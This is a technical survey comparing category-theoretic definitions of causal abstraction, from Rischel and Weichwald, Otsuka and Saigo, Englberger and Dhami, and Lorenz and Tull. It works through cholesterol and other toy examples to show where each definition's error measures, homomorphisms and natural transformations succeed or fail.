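Not every common measure of error has these properties. Rischel and Weichwald give an example using a model M, in which two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Each has settings from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the temperature scale also runs from 1 to 100. The probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100, to 1/n³ if only the first is at 100, and to 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting.

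The first simplification, M′, deletes the arrow from the second machine to the temperature and averages over that machine's settings. When the first machine is at 100, M′ gives the 1/n³ distribution weight 0.99 and the 1/n² distribution weight 0.01. The second simplification, M″, also deletes the arrow from the first machine, so it predicts the same temperatures however the machines are set. All three models have the same variables, so the measurement functions and intervention kernels are identities, and the errors come only from the missing arrows.

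Now set both machines to 100. One common measure of the difference between a reference distribution p and a prediction q is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). It gives these results, next to those for the Jensen-Shannon distance:

| Simplification | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| M to M′ | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| M′ to M″ | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
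| M to M″ directly | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The figures use natural logarithms; in bits, the three distances are 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45. By the Kullback-Leibler divergence, each step has a small error, yet the error of the composite is two and a half times the sum of the two. The models' predictions differ greatly, with the temperature exceeding 1 in 39% of cases according to M, 17% according to M′ and about 1% according to M″. In *Compositional Abstraction Error* (2022), another of his notebooks, Zennaro re-creates the example in code and finds by simulation that a suitable metric does bound the error of the composite.

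Rischel and Weichwald prove that for any two positive numbers ε and K, there are two steps with divergences of at most ε whose composite has a divergence above K. For example, suppose that three successive models give a rare event probabilities of 1%, 0.01% and e^(−1000). The divergences of the two steps are only about 0.04 and 0.10, because the second step's large log probability ratio has a weight of just 0.0001. Comparing the first model directly with the third gives a similarly large logarithm a weight of 0.01, so the divergence is 9.9. A modeller who checked each new model only against its predecessor would not notice this larger divergence.

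The *Wasserstein distance* fails for another reason. It measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, so it needs a distance between outcomes. If two outcomes are 1 apart, the distributions that put all their probability on one or the other are also 1 apart. A map that relabels the outcomes as points 2 apart doubles this distance, but composing with a map should never increase it. The usual remedy is to allow only *short* maps, which do not stretch distances. Adding L and H to get total cholesterol is not short under straight-line distance, because the states (0,0) and (1,1) are about 1.4 apart but their totals are 2 apart. It is short if the distance between low-level states is the sum of the differences in L and in H.

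### Total cholesterol with an intervention kernel

The only prediction of the T → D model that can fail is the risk of 0.4 under do(T=1). The low-level risk is 0.2 + 0.4w, where w is the share of interventions that work through LDL:

| Share through LDL (w) | Low-level risk under do(T=1) | Error of the abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

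The last row can be checked from the entropies. Risks of 0.4 and 0.6 each have an entropy of 0.971 bits, and their average, an even chance of disease, has an entropy of 1 bit. The divergence is the difference, 0.029, and its square root is 0.17.

For w = 1, changing the model's risk at T = 1 from 0.4 to 0.6 makes do(T=1) exact. But the model then misdescribes untreated people, half of whom have T = 1 and a risk of 0.4, and the error only falls to 0.12. With the graph T → D, the error can be 0 only if experimenters use LDL and HDL in the same proportions as occur among untreated people with T = 1.

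At w = 0.5, the error is 0 even though the original problem remains. The model gives the correct average over many patients, but it is wrong both for those who reach T = 1 through LDL and for those who reach it through HDL. A doctor who knows which diet a patient is on should not use the figure of 0.4.

Rischel and Weichwald accept this dependence on the kernel because they think a model's predictions about an intervention have no definite meaning until someone specifies how to carry it out. In their example of total cholesterol, the ambiguity does little harm if doctors only ever prescribe a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL. The kernel records that restriction where others can inspect it, which is a good reason to prefer it to an unstated assumption. They also expect a large error whenever the implementations of one intervention have substantially different effects, but the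 example with w = 0.5 is an exception. The formula averages over implementations before comparing the result with the prediction, so deviations in opposite directions cancel. To detect them, one would have to report the error for each implementation separately.

### Errors that do not cancel

The idea of weighting the implementations comes from *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern. Their *intervention distribution* also specifies how likely each low-level intervention is, given the high-level one. It must give positive probability to exactly those allowed low-level interventions that translate to the high-level one. The kernel with w = 1 would therefore be inadmissible unless the modeller also removed do(L=0, H=1) from the allowed interventions.

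They measure the distance between the abstracted low-level outcome and the high-level outcome for each context and implementation, and only then average over both. They take the largest average across high-level interventions and choose the translation of contexts that minimizes it. Suppose a wrong prediction about disease counts as a distance of 1 and a single background number determines who falls ill, as in the original toy model. At w = 0.5, the high-level model is then wrong about 20% of patients under either implementation, so the distance is 0.2, whereas the error in FinMod is 0.

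Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern consider it an advantage that the modeller chooses the metric on outcomes, since one researcher may care about errors in height and another about errors in gender. Rischel and Weichwald object that this forces people to decide how much high-level variables matter before they know whether those variables are any good. They add that someone who knows a model's purpose well enough to choose a metric could directly evaluate the decisions it leads to. The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids the choice but ignores how far apart outcomes are, so predicting a temperature of 2 when the true value is 1 counts as much as predicting 100.

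A metric on outcomes also complicates composition. If a high-level model exactly abstracts one detailed model, and that model is within α of a second detailed model, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern can guarantee only that the high-level model is within kα of the second, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between the two detailed models' outcomes. Rischel and Weichwald observe that their theorem would carry over to this kind of metric, with the Wasserstein distance in place of theirs, as long as all maps are short, which keeps k from exceeding 1.

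### Error relative to reality

The low-level model, the standard so far, is itself only an approximation, and a simpler model can be closer to reality than the one it simplifies. Rischel and Weichwald propose a game to define a model's error relative to reality. Player A picks an intervention and tells player B what it is. A then flips a coin to decide whether to carry out the intervention and measure the result, or to draw a result from the model. B sees the result but not the coin, and states a probability p that the result is real. B scores 1 + log₂ p if it is real, and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it comes from the model.

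A player who always answers 1/2 scores 0. The best strategy is to state the true conditional probability, and its expected score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between reality and the model. If the low-level cholesterol model is true and experimenters always use LDL to reach T = 1, then after do(T=1) B's best answers are 0.6 on seeing disease and 0.4 on seeing none, for an average score of 0.029 bits per round.

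Let e(M) be the best expected score against M under the worst intervention. For an arrow f: M → M′, the triangle inequality gives

√e(M′) ≤ √e(M) + error(f).

If experiments give e(M) = 0.01 for a detailed model M, and a simplification of M has an error of 0.17, the simpler model's score is at most (0.1 + 0.17)² ≈ 0.07. No new experiments are needed to get this bound, but it assumes that people carry out high-level interventions in the proportions given by the kernel. If doctors switch to other diets, the kernel has to be replaced and the error recalculated.

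### Graphs enter only through predictions

The map on variables in FinMod ignores the arrows of the causal graphs, so, as Zennaro notes in his review, an abstraction can drop or reverse causal links. For example, the definition allows an arrow from the low-level model to a high-level model with the graph D → T and the same joint distribution as the T → D model. This reversed model is exactly right about untreated people but wrong about an intervention. With equal weights for LDL and HDL, its error is 0.30, because it predicts that do(T=0) leaves the risk at 0.4 when the true risk is 0.1.

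## Otsuka and Saigo: natural transformations between models with related graphs

Two models of the same system can have different variables and graphs. Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, ask when such models capture the same causal structure. Their criterion compares the graphs first, then the probabilities. The graph comparison rules out the reversed model D → T, whereas FinMod admits that model and gives it a large error.

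### Translating the diagrams of one graph into those of another

A *graph homomorphism* φ maps each low-level variable to a high-level variable so that, for every arrow X → Y in the low-level graph, the high-level graph contains the arrow φ(X) → φ(Y). It may map several low-level variables to the same high-level one. In the cholesterol example, φ maps L and H to T, and D to itself. The arrows L → D and H → D both become T → D, which is in the high-level graph. If the high-level graph were D → T instead, φ would not be a homomorphism.

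Zennaro notes that under this rule, every low-level variable must have a high-level counterpart, and an abstraction cannot drop or reverse a causal link. But the high-level graph may contain variables and arrows that correspond to nothing at the low level. Constructive abstraction, by contrast, may leave out low-level variables, but every high-level variable must correspond to a cluster of low-level variables.

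A homomorphism φ induces a functor Φ from the free category of the low-level graph to that of the high-level graph. Φ maps each wire X to a wire φ(X), and the box for Y's mechanism to the box for φ(Y)'s mechanism. If φ(Y) has other parents, the new box has extra wires for them.

### Φ-abstraction

Let M be the low-level model and N the high-level one, both written as functors to FinStoch. The composite N ∘ Φ first translates a low-level diagram and then evaluates it in the high-level model, so it has the same source as M. N is a *Φ-abstraction* of M if there is a natural transformation α from M to N ∘ Φ. For a single arrow X → Y with mechanism f, this means

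N(Φ(f)) ∘ α_X = α_Y ∘ M(f).

This is the same square as for two models of one graph, except that the high-level model evaluates Φ(f) instead of f. Unlike τ, the translations α_X and α_Y may be random. If they are all invertible in FinStoch, α is a *natural isomorphism*, and the models are *Φ-equivalent*.

In Otsuka and Saigo's numerical example, X affects Y and Z, and the high-level graph is U → W. The homomorphism sends X to U, and both Y and Z to W. X, Y and Z have three values each, and U and W have two. The translation α_Y turns y₁, y₂ and y₃ into w₁ with probabilities 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and α_Z turns z₁, z₂ and z₃ into w₁ with probabilities 0.09, 0.39 and 0.79. In the high-level model, w₁ has probability 0.627 given u₁ and 0.293 given u₂.

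| X | Distribution of Y | Distribution of Z | P(u₁) under α_X | P(w₁) through Y | P(w₁) through Z | P(w₁) through U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| x₂ | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| x₃ | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

In the first row, the route through Y gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the route through U gives 0.8 × 0.627 + 0.2 × 0.293 = 0.56. Using the published numbers, the two routes give different results in the last row. They match if α_X sends x₃ to u₁ with probability 0.05 instead of 0.3.

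Y and Z each have their own translation into W, and each route must give the right distribution by itself. The calculation never combines a value of Y with a value of Z. In the translated diagram, the wire for U still splits in two, and each branch runs into its own copy of the box for W. Otsuka and Saigo consider it an advantage that the diagram keeps the two routes separate. They compare an arrow in a causal graph to the fact that a theorem is provable, and a box to a particular proof.

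### Interventions

Unlike an exact transformation, a Φ-abstraction does not refer to a chosen set of interventions, because if the mechanisms agree, the interventions are supposed to agree too. Otsuka and Saigo use the cuts of Jacobs and colleagues, which replace a variable's box with a fresh value, but they allow that value any distribution the model specifies, not only the uniform one. This allows three levels to merge into two.

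Cutting a set S of high-level variables corresponds to cutting φ⁻¹(S), the set of all low-level variables that φ sends into S. To intervene on W, one has to intervene on both Y and Z. The translation also respects combined interventions: cutting one set and then another corresponds to cutting their low-level counterparts in turn. The theorem states that if N is a Φ-abstraction of M, then for every S there is a natural transformation

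from M ∘ cut_φ⁻¹(S) to N ∘ cut_S ∘ Φ.

The proof first shows that surgery and translation commute:

cut_S ∘ Φ = Φ ∘ cut_φ⁻¹(S).

Both sides replace the same boxes with fresh values and relabel the rest. The high-level model after the intervention is therefore N ∘ Φ ∘ cut_φ⁻¹(S). α relates M to N ∘ Φ on every low-level diagram, including those that result from surgery. The same α therefore relates the two models before and after the intervention, provided it also translates the fresh low-level values into the fresh high-level ones.

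This condition matters when α is random. In the example, α_Y produces w₁ with probability at most 0.7 for every value of Y. So no intervention on Y and Z translates into do(W=w₁), although Otsuka and Saigo want every high-level intervention to have a low-level implementation.

They also conclude that, for finite models, every Φ-abstraction is an exact transformation in the sense of Rubenstein and colleagues. Their proof sketch considers the distribution of each variable separately, which is not enough if α is random. Suppose X is fixed at x₁. Translating X and Y separately gives U and W the right individual distributions but the wrong joint distribution. The pair (u₁, w₁) gets probability 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.45, but its probability in the high-level model is 0.8 × 0.627 = 0.50, because W depends on the value U took.

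The underlying problem is that the free category contains copying arrows as well as boxes. When each variable is translated separately, the square for copying X commutes only if α_X is deterministic. Otsuka and Saigo check only the squares for the boxes.

### When an abstraction exists

Random translations also make it too easy to find an abstraction. For any mechanism f from X to Y, one can choose f as α_X and α_Y as the high-level mechanism. Both routes then apply f followed by α_Y, so the square commutes. If X is a person's LDL level and Y is heart disease, the high-level "LDL level" is a simulated diagnosis. Otsuka and Saigo list this among the trivial cases and turn to deterministic translations, where they can state exactly when an abstraction exists.

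Let τ_X and τ_Y be surjective functions that merge values of X and of Y. Values mapped to the same high-level value form a *cell*. The mechanism f is *causally homogeneous* if the total probability it assigns to each cell of Y is the same for all values in the same cell of X. Suppose one LDL level leads to mild disease with probability 0.2 and severe disease with probability 0.1, and a second level reverses these figures. The two levels can merge if the high-level model distinguishes only "ill" from "healthy", since both carry a 0.3 risk of disease, but not if it also distinguishes mild from severe disease.

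A high-level mechanism g that makes the square commute exists if and only if f is causally homogeneous. If g exists, its prediction depends only on the cell of x, so all values in that cell must have the same effect on the cells of Y. Conversely, if f is homogeneous, the shared probabilities define g. Modellers can therefore test for homogeneity one matrix at a time. Homogeneity has the same content as the abstract invariance condition of Xia and Bareinboim.

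Φ-equivalence is much stricter about values. Its translations can only relabel them, because a stochastic matrix has a stochastic inverse only if it is a permutation matrix. The matrix for the LDL drug, for example, has the inverse (1, 0; −4, 5), whose second row is not a probability distribution.

The definition is less strict about variables. Suppose a family's diet affects the cholesterol of two siblings through identical mechanisms, and nothing else connects their cholesterol levels. The model with both siblings is Φ-equivalent to the model with one, since φ can send both cholesterol variables to the same variable and every translation can be the identity. Yet only the first model determines how often both siblings have high cholesterol, so Φ-equivalent models use the same mechanisms but can't always be used to answer the same questions.

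### Total cholesterol

Otsuka and Saigo introduce their subject with a version of the cholesterol example in which diet affects LDL (L) and HDL (H). A homomorphism merges L and H into total cholesterol (T), but the functor has to send L ⊗ H to T ⊗ T, two wires that each carry a total, while the high-level box for disease (D) has only one input. The free category of T → D contains three diagrams from T ⊗ T to D. One uses the first wire and discards the second, another does the reverse, and the third discards both and draws a new total from the mechanism of T.

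Each of these diagrams leaves at least one wire unused. Since α_L takes only L as input and α_H takes only H, the high-level risk can depend on one kind of cholesterol but not on both. The best choice for α_L is to guess the total at random, sending L = 1 to T = 1 or T = 2 with equal probability. This reproduces the distribution of T, but with the wire from L, everyone with high LDL gets a risk of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, while the true risks are 0.6 and 0.7. The square fails to commute even if LDL and HDL have equal effects, because the risk still depends on both. It would commute only if the translation of D erased the difference between ill and healthy people.

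When Otsuka and Saigo apply their homogeneity test to cholesterol, they instead use a single function from pairs of levels to totals. Their total has two values, and three of the four combinations map to the same one, so the test requires those three to have the same risk. If the remaining combination is "both high", the toy model fails because the three risks are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2.

For T = L + H, this version of the test agrees with the τ-based definitions, and it is clearly what a modeller would want. However, a joint function from L ⊗ H to a single T is not part of a natural transformation from M to N ∘ Φ, because Φ sends the pair to two wires. The paper can be read either way, since it describes α once as a family of maps from single low-level variables and once as maps from whole clusters.

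### Is the definition too narrow?

Englberger and Dhami, in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, object that the definition has no straightforward way to cluster variables. Their example merges the chain A → B → C into a single variable. They assume that a homomorphism exists and find no suitable natural transformation. But no such homomorphism exists, because it would have to map the arrow A → B to an arrow from the merged variable to itself, which an acyclic graph cannot contain.

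They also object that homomorphisms are too restrictive, since none maps A → B → C to A → C. The objection is correct, because a homomorphism sends a chain of n arrows to a chain of n arrows, so a Φ-abstraction can never shorten a causal chain. For example, it cannot omit tar from smoking → tar → cancer, although leaving out intermediate steps is one of the most common ways to simplify a model.

Another complaint is that Φ-abstraction does not recover the existing definitions, whereas Englberger and Dhami present an equivalence theorem for their own. This comparison is less convincing because Lorenz and Tull found that the equivalence theorem does not hold as stated.

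Lorenz and Tull describe Φ-abstraction as most suitable for "equivalent" models rather than genuine abstraction. The definitions support this judgment for variables. Low-level variables can merge only if each of them separately plays the role of the high-level variable, which is true of the two siblings but not of the components of total cholesterol. The judgment is too harsh for values, since a Φ-abstraction can reduce a hundred LDL levels to two if the mechanisms are homogeneous. The homogeneity theorem gives the exact conditions under which this real loss of detail is harmless.

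### Processes inside processes

In later work, Otsuka and Saigo use string diagrams to model causation as a network of processes rather than as a relation between events. Their informal overview, *The process theory of causality* (2022), lists a formal mapping between micro-level and macro-level models among the benefits of this view. *Modeling Causal Processes*, by Otsuka, Hayashi and colleagues, adds a different way to relate levels. It draws photosynthesis as a single box, opens the box to show two reactions connected by the energy carrier ATP, and then opens each reaction to show its enzymes. A 2026 poster on this work from the Japanese research center RIKEN AIP still refers to the 2022 definition for causal abstraction.

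But the photosynthesis example does not fit that definition. At the finer level, sunlight affects ATP and ATP affects glucose, while at the coarser level a single box leads directly from sunlight to glucose, so abstraction shortens the chain. Opening a box replaces a high-level mechanism with a low-level diagram, which requires a functor in the opposite direction to Φ. Such a functor can also send the single wire T to the pair L ⊗ H.

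## Englberger and Dhami: natural transformations that merge variables and values

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* defines causal abstraction using a functor ι (iota) from high-level diagrams to low-level ones, the opposite direction to Otsuka and Saigo's. ι replaces each high-level variable with its cluster and each high-level box with a diagram of low-level boxes. In the cholesterol example, ι sends the wire T to the pair L ⊗ H, the box for T to the boxes l and h side by side, and the high-level box for disease to d.

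As before, M is the low-level model and N the high-level one. The composite M ∘ ι evaluates a high-level diagram with low-level mechanisms. N is an abstraction of M if there is a natural transformation τ from M ∘ ι to N whose components are all deterministic. For a high-level variable Y with box y, this requires

τ_Y ∘ M(ι(y)) = N(y) ∘ τ_Pa(Y).

Running the low-level diagram and then summarizing its output must give the same result as summarizing the inputs and then running the high-level mechanism. Checking this condition for each high-level box is enough, because deterministic maps commute with copying and discarding, and every diagram consists of boxes, copies and discards. The functor ι merges variables and τ merges values, so one abstraction can do both.

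For total cholesterol, τ_T adds L and H, and τ_D leaves D unchanged. The square for T commutes because the four equally likely pairs give totals of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The square for D does not commute because (1,0) and (0,1) have the same total but different risks. It would commute if LDL and HDL had equal effects, but Φ-abstraction would fail even then.

### Deleting and merging nodes

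The diagram for an interventional distribution such as P(Y | do(X)) uses each box at most once, because each variable gets its value only once. Englberger and Dhami require ι to embed the high-level diagrams of this kind into the low-level ones. They prove that such an ι exists exactly when one can turn the low-level graph into the high-level graph, without creating cycles, by repeating two operations:

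- delete a node that has at most one child, and draw arrows from its parents to that child;
- merge two nodes into one that keeps all their arrows to and from other nodes.

Deletion can remove tar from smoking → tar → cancer, but a Φ-abstraction cannot. The functor then sends the high-level box for cancer to the box for tar followed by the low-level box for cancer. If a modeller instead merges smoking and tar, the box for the merged node becomes a diagram in which smoking's output splits into two branches, one leaving the diagram and the other feeding the box for tar.

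A node with two children is a common cause, or *confounder*, and deleting it would remove the link between its effects. Suppose diet determines both LDL and HDL, with a rich diet raising both and a light diet lowering both. Without the node for diet, ι would have to put one copy of diet's box into the diagram for L and another into the diagram for H, and the two copies would draw diets independently. If both diets are equally common, L and H would then agree only half the time, whereas they always agree in the low-level model.

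The definition was meant to hold exactly when the two models agree on all interventional distributions. After a correction by Lorenz and Tull, it requires more than this agreement.

### Abstractions in stages

Suppose the risk of disease were 0.1 if both kinds of cholesterol were low and 0.4 otherwise. A modeller could replace L and H with their total, then merge totals of 1 and 2 into "raised". Both steps are abstractions under the definition, and so is their composite, which sends (0,0) to "low" and every other pair to "raised".

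To see why this works in general, let K be the intermediate model, with (ι₁, τ₁) relating M to K and (ι₂, τ₂) relating K to N. The composite uses ι₁ after ι₂ on diagrams and τ₂ after τ₁ on values. For a high-level box y,

τ₂ ∘ τ₁ ∘ M(ι₁(ι₂(y))) = τ₂ ∘ K(ι₂(y)) ∘ τ₁ = N(y) ∘ τ₂ ∘ τ₁.

The first equality is the square for τ₁ and the second is the square for τ₂. The first applies τ₁ to all of ι₂(y), which can be a large diagram with copying, so commuting with single boxes would not be enough for τ₁.

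Causal models and their abstractions therefore form a category. In *One Model to Rule Them All*, Englberger and Dhami (2026) use a similar category to merge models that share an abstraction.

### Do-calculus on clustered graphs

Merging nodes is also useful when nobody knows the full graph. Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, consider the effect of the drug lisinopril on stroke. Age, blood pressure, other illnesses and medication history all matter, but a data scientist may not know how they affect one another. The scientist can put all four into one cluster and specify only the arrows between clusters. A double-headed arrow between two clusters means that a hidden common cause may affect both.

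Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for when one may ignore an observation, treat an intervention as an observation, or ignore an intervention. Each rule applies if certain variables are d-separated in an edited version of the graph. Anand and colleagues prove that any conclusion one derives with these rules on the clustered graph holds for every compatible detailed graph. In their example, the drug affects stroke through sleep quality, so one can compute its effect in the same way as the effect of smoking, with sleep quality in place of tar.

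Englberger and Dhami extend this theorem to graphs in which the modeller has deleted nodes as well as merged them. Their proof uses Fritz and Klingler's version of d-separation, which tests whether parts of a diagram are connected. The functor ι replaces wires and boxes with larger pieces but never connects separate parts. Two clusters that are disconnected in the high-level diagram are therefore also disconnected in the low-level one, and every rule that applies at the high level also applies at the low level.

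The theorem applies to clusters that keep all their values. It allows a modeller to reason about the pair (L,H) as one variable. Replacing the pair with its total also requires the squares for τ to commute.

The converse of the theorem does not hold, because clustering can hide information needed to compute an effect. If the scientist groups sleep quality with blood pressure, and age with other illnesses, the effect of lisinopril can no longer be computed from the clustered graph. Adding medication history to the second group creates a cycle, because the drug affects sleep, blood pressure affects other illnesses, and medication history affects who gets the drug.

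Later work addresses both problems. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) identifies "plain" clusters, for which merging never changes which effects are computable. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) gives a version of the do-calculus for arbitrary clusterings, including those with cycles. Its rules depend on the number of variables in each cluster, but a modeller who does not know a cluster's size can safely assume it has three.

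### Are strong abstractions always constructive?

In the definition with τ, the abstraction map always splits into one map for each cluster, as in a constructive abstraction, because the functors represent the joint values of two variables as pairs. Englberger and Dhami also allow *lax* functors, for which joint values need not correspond to pairs. They use lax functors to challenge Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive.

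In one of their examples, two variables span a plane, and the concepts lie along perpendicular directions that do not match the axes, as can happen with features in neural networks. With coordinates x₁ and x₂, the concepts could be u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. Both concepts depend on both coordinates, so the variables cannot be divided into clusters, one for each concept. Another example has three concepts in the same plane.

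These examples do not refute the conjecture, because they are not strong abstractions under Beckers and Halpern's definition. A strong abstraction needs a low-level do-intervention that translates to do(u=1), and that intervention must force u to be 1 while leaving v free. But a do-intervention can only set coordinates. Setting x₁ alone leaves u free, and setting both fixes v as well. The example with three concepts also fails because τ is not surjective. Any two of the concepts determine the third, so most combinations of values never occur.

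The examples show that the conjecture depends on which low-level interventions one allows. If an experimenter could set u directly without fixing v, the abstraction would satisfy every high-level do-intervention without having clusters. Lorenz and Tull similarly observe that, in their own version of strong abstraction, allowing only do-interventions at the low level is equivalent to having separate clusters. Their version differs from Beckers and Halpern's in other ways, so the original conjecture remains open.

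### Grouping values by what they cause or by what causes them

Englberger and Dhami also give a second definition, which they call *effect-focused*. It keeps ι but reverses the natural transformation. Each component ε_X (epsilon) is now a kernel from a high-level value to the low-level values it summarizes, and it may be random. Summarizing the result must always return the original high-level value. The square becomes

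ε_Y ∘ N(y) = M(ι(y)) ∘ ε_Pa(Y).

The squares force ε to equal the low-level model's conditional probabilities, so the modeller cannot choose it freely, unlike the intervention kernel in FinMod. For example, ε_T must split T = 1 equally between high LDL and high HDL, because the two are equally common among untreated people with T = 1.

A chain A → B → C shows how the definitions differ. Let A be one of two diets, B a blood marker with levels low, medium and high, and C a disease. A modeller wants to merge medium and high into "raised" and keep the chain structure. The table gives three invented versions of the low-level model, with marker levels listed in the order low, medium, high.

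| Version | Marker levels, diet 0 | Marker levels, diet 1 | Disease risk by level | Risk if raised, diet 0 | Risk if raised, diet 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

In version 1, medium and high have the same effect on disease. The definition with τ groups values by their effects, so it allows the two to be merged. This holds even if the diet changes the mix of medium and high, because the mix doesn't affect the risk.

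In version 2, the two levels carry different risks, but both diets produce the levels in the ratio 3 to 1. The effect-focused definition groups values by what causes them, so it permits this merger. Once we know that someone's marker is raised, the exact level gives no further information about the diet. The merged variable is therefore a *sufficient statistic* for the diet.

In version 3, neither condition holds. Among people with a raised marker, those on diet 1 have a higher risk, so diet would seem to affect the disease by some route other than the marker, and the merged model would need an extra arrow from A to C. Englberger and Dhami show that, apart from coincidences between the two mechanisms, a chain remains a chain only if one of the two conditions holds.

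Both conditions make the merged model right about people on either diet, but they differ for interventions on the marker. In version 1, a drug that sets the marker to "raised" leads to a risk of 0.3, whichever level it produces. In version 2, the risk is 0.2 if the drug produces medium levels and 0.6 if it produces high ones, so the merged model's prediction of 0.3 is right only for a drug that produces medium and high levels in the ratio 3 to 1.

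Englberger and Dhami apply the effect-focused definition to Beckers and Halpern's voting example, now with 100 voters. The definition can group voters who respond in the same way to the advertisements, even if some were more favorable from the start. Suppose Ann votes yes with probability 1/2 and Bob with probability 1/5, independently, and an advertisement doubles the odds for both, raising the probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3. If exactly one of them votes yes, it is Ann in 80% of cases, with or without the advertisement. The number of yes votes therefore contains all the information the two votes give about whether the advertisement ran. If the advertisement instead added 20 percentage points to each probability, the single yes vote would be Ann's in 78% of cases, and the definition would not allow merging the two voters.

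Similar rules exist for Markov chains, which move from state to state according to a fixed stochastic matrix P. As *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) explains, *ordinary lumpability* restricts the rates at which states in a group lead to other groups, and *exact lumpability* restricts the rates at which other groups lead to them. In *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024), the conditions are

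PΛ = ΛΠ and AP = ΠA,

where Π is the matrix of the smaller chain, Λ merges states, and A spreads each group evenly over its states. These are the squares for τ and ε, with Λ as τ and A as ε. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) generalizes the second condition to uneven proportions, as the effect-focused definition does. For causal models, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) had already grouped causes by their effects, and effects by whether they are equally likely after every manipulation of the cause.

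### Random translations and copying

The effect-focused definition seems to solve the cholesterol problem. Let ε_T send 0 to (0,0), 1 to (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, and 2 to (1,1), and let ε_D leave D unchanged. The square for T commutes because ε_T turns the distribution of totals back into four equally likely pairs. The square for D also commutes because the even split at T = 1 gives the high-level risk of 0.4.

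However, the two models give different joint distributions. In the low-level model, the combination L=1, H=0, D=1 has probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. In the high-level model, T=1 and D=1 occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Translating T=1 back into a pair gives (1,0) half the time, so the combination has probability 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The discrepancy comes from the dot in the diagram where the wire for T splits into one branch to the output and another to the disease mechanism. In the low-level model, both branches carry the same pair, so disease is evidence of high LDL. The translation instead draws the output pair without regard to whether the person is ill. The same problem appears in the square for copying T. If we translate T = 1 and then copy the pair, the two copies always match, but if we copy T first and translate each copy separately, the resulting pairs match only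 half the time.

Translating T and D jointly does not solve the problem. Among ill people with T = 1, three quarters have high LDL, and a joint translation could use that fraction to reproduce this distribution. But the free category also contains diagrams in which the disease mechanism receives a different total from the one in the output. In those diagrams, disease gives no information about the output pair, so the correct fraction is one half, and a single translation cannot use both fractions.

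As written, the effect-focused definition fails because, like Φ-abstraction with random translations, it violates the squares for copying. These squares commute only if the components are deterministic, a condition Fritz includes in his definition of transformations between such functors. Since ε equals the low-level conditional probabilities, it is deterministic only if a single value in each group has positive probability, so the definition rules out any real merging of values.

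A weaker definition requires the squares to commute only for the diagrams of interventional distributions. The voting example then works, because the random translation applies only to vote totals, which affect nothing else and so never need to be copied. The total cholesterol example still fails, because the joint distribution of T and D is one of these diagrams. It works only if the squares have to commute just for the mechanisms.

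That version is too weak to guarantee a good abstraction because it doesn't restrict how a modeller groups the values of a variable without causes. For example, let T′ be 1 if exactly one kind of cholesterol is high and 0 otherwise. The average risk is 0.4 in both groups, so the squares commute for a high-level model in which T′ has no effect on disease, even though LDL and HDL both affect it.

If the squares for the mechanisms commute, the merged model's predictions are guaranteed to be correct for a chain, but not for a variable with two effects. Suppose cholesterol also causes strokes, with the same risks as for heart disease, and that the two illnesses are independent given L and H. If do(T=1) is carried out equally often through LDL and HDL, the probability of having both illnesses is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.20. In the high-level model, the illnesses are independent given T, so the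 predicted probability is 0.4² = 0.16, even though all the squares commute. Rischel and Weichwald's error would detect this difference because it compares the joint distribution of all the high-level variables.

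## Lorenz and Tull: abstraction as agreement on a chosen set of queries

Any definition of abstraction that uses natural transformations must specify which diagrams the two models have to agree on. Lorenz and Tull make this choice an explicit part of the definition by having the modeller list the relevant questions, called *queries*. For example, a query might be how setting total cholesterol affects heart disease. Its answer is a stochastic matrix with one row for each value of total cholesterol. An abstraction pairs the queries of one model with those of another and is a natural transformation between their answers. Different lists of queries give several earlier definitions.

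### Mechanisms and queries

A model in this framework has two functors. One represents the model's structure by sending the box for each mechanism to a matrix, as before. The other sends each query, which is a box in a separate category, to its answer. Models with different structures can share a query. For example, "how does smoking affect cancer?" has an answer in both smoking → tar → cancer and smoking → cancer.

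Lorenz and Tull call a query *abstract* if it corresponds to a diagram of mechanisms, so that evaluating the diagram gives the answer. Their main example is do(S), which opens the model at a set S of variables without setting their values. The *concrete* query do(S=s) also feeds the value s into the open wires. In the cholesterol model, do(L,H) with output D is the whole disease mechanism, and the concrete query do(L=1, H=0) selects one of its four rows.

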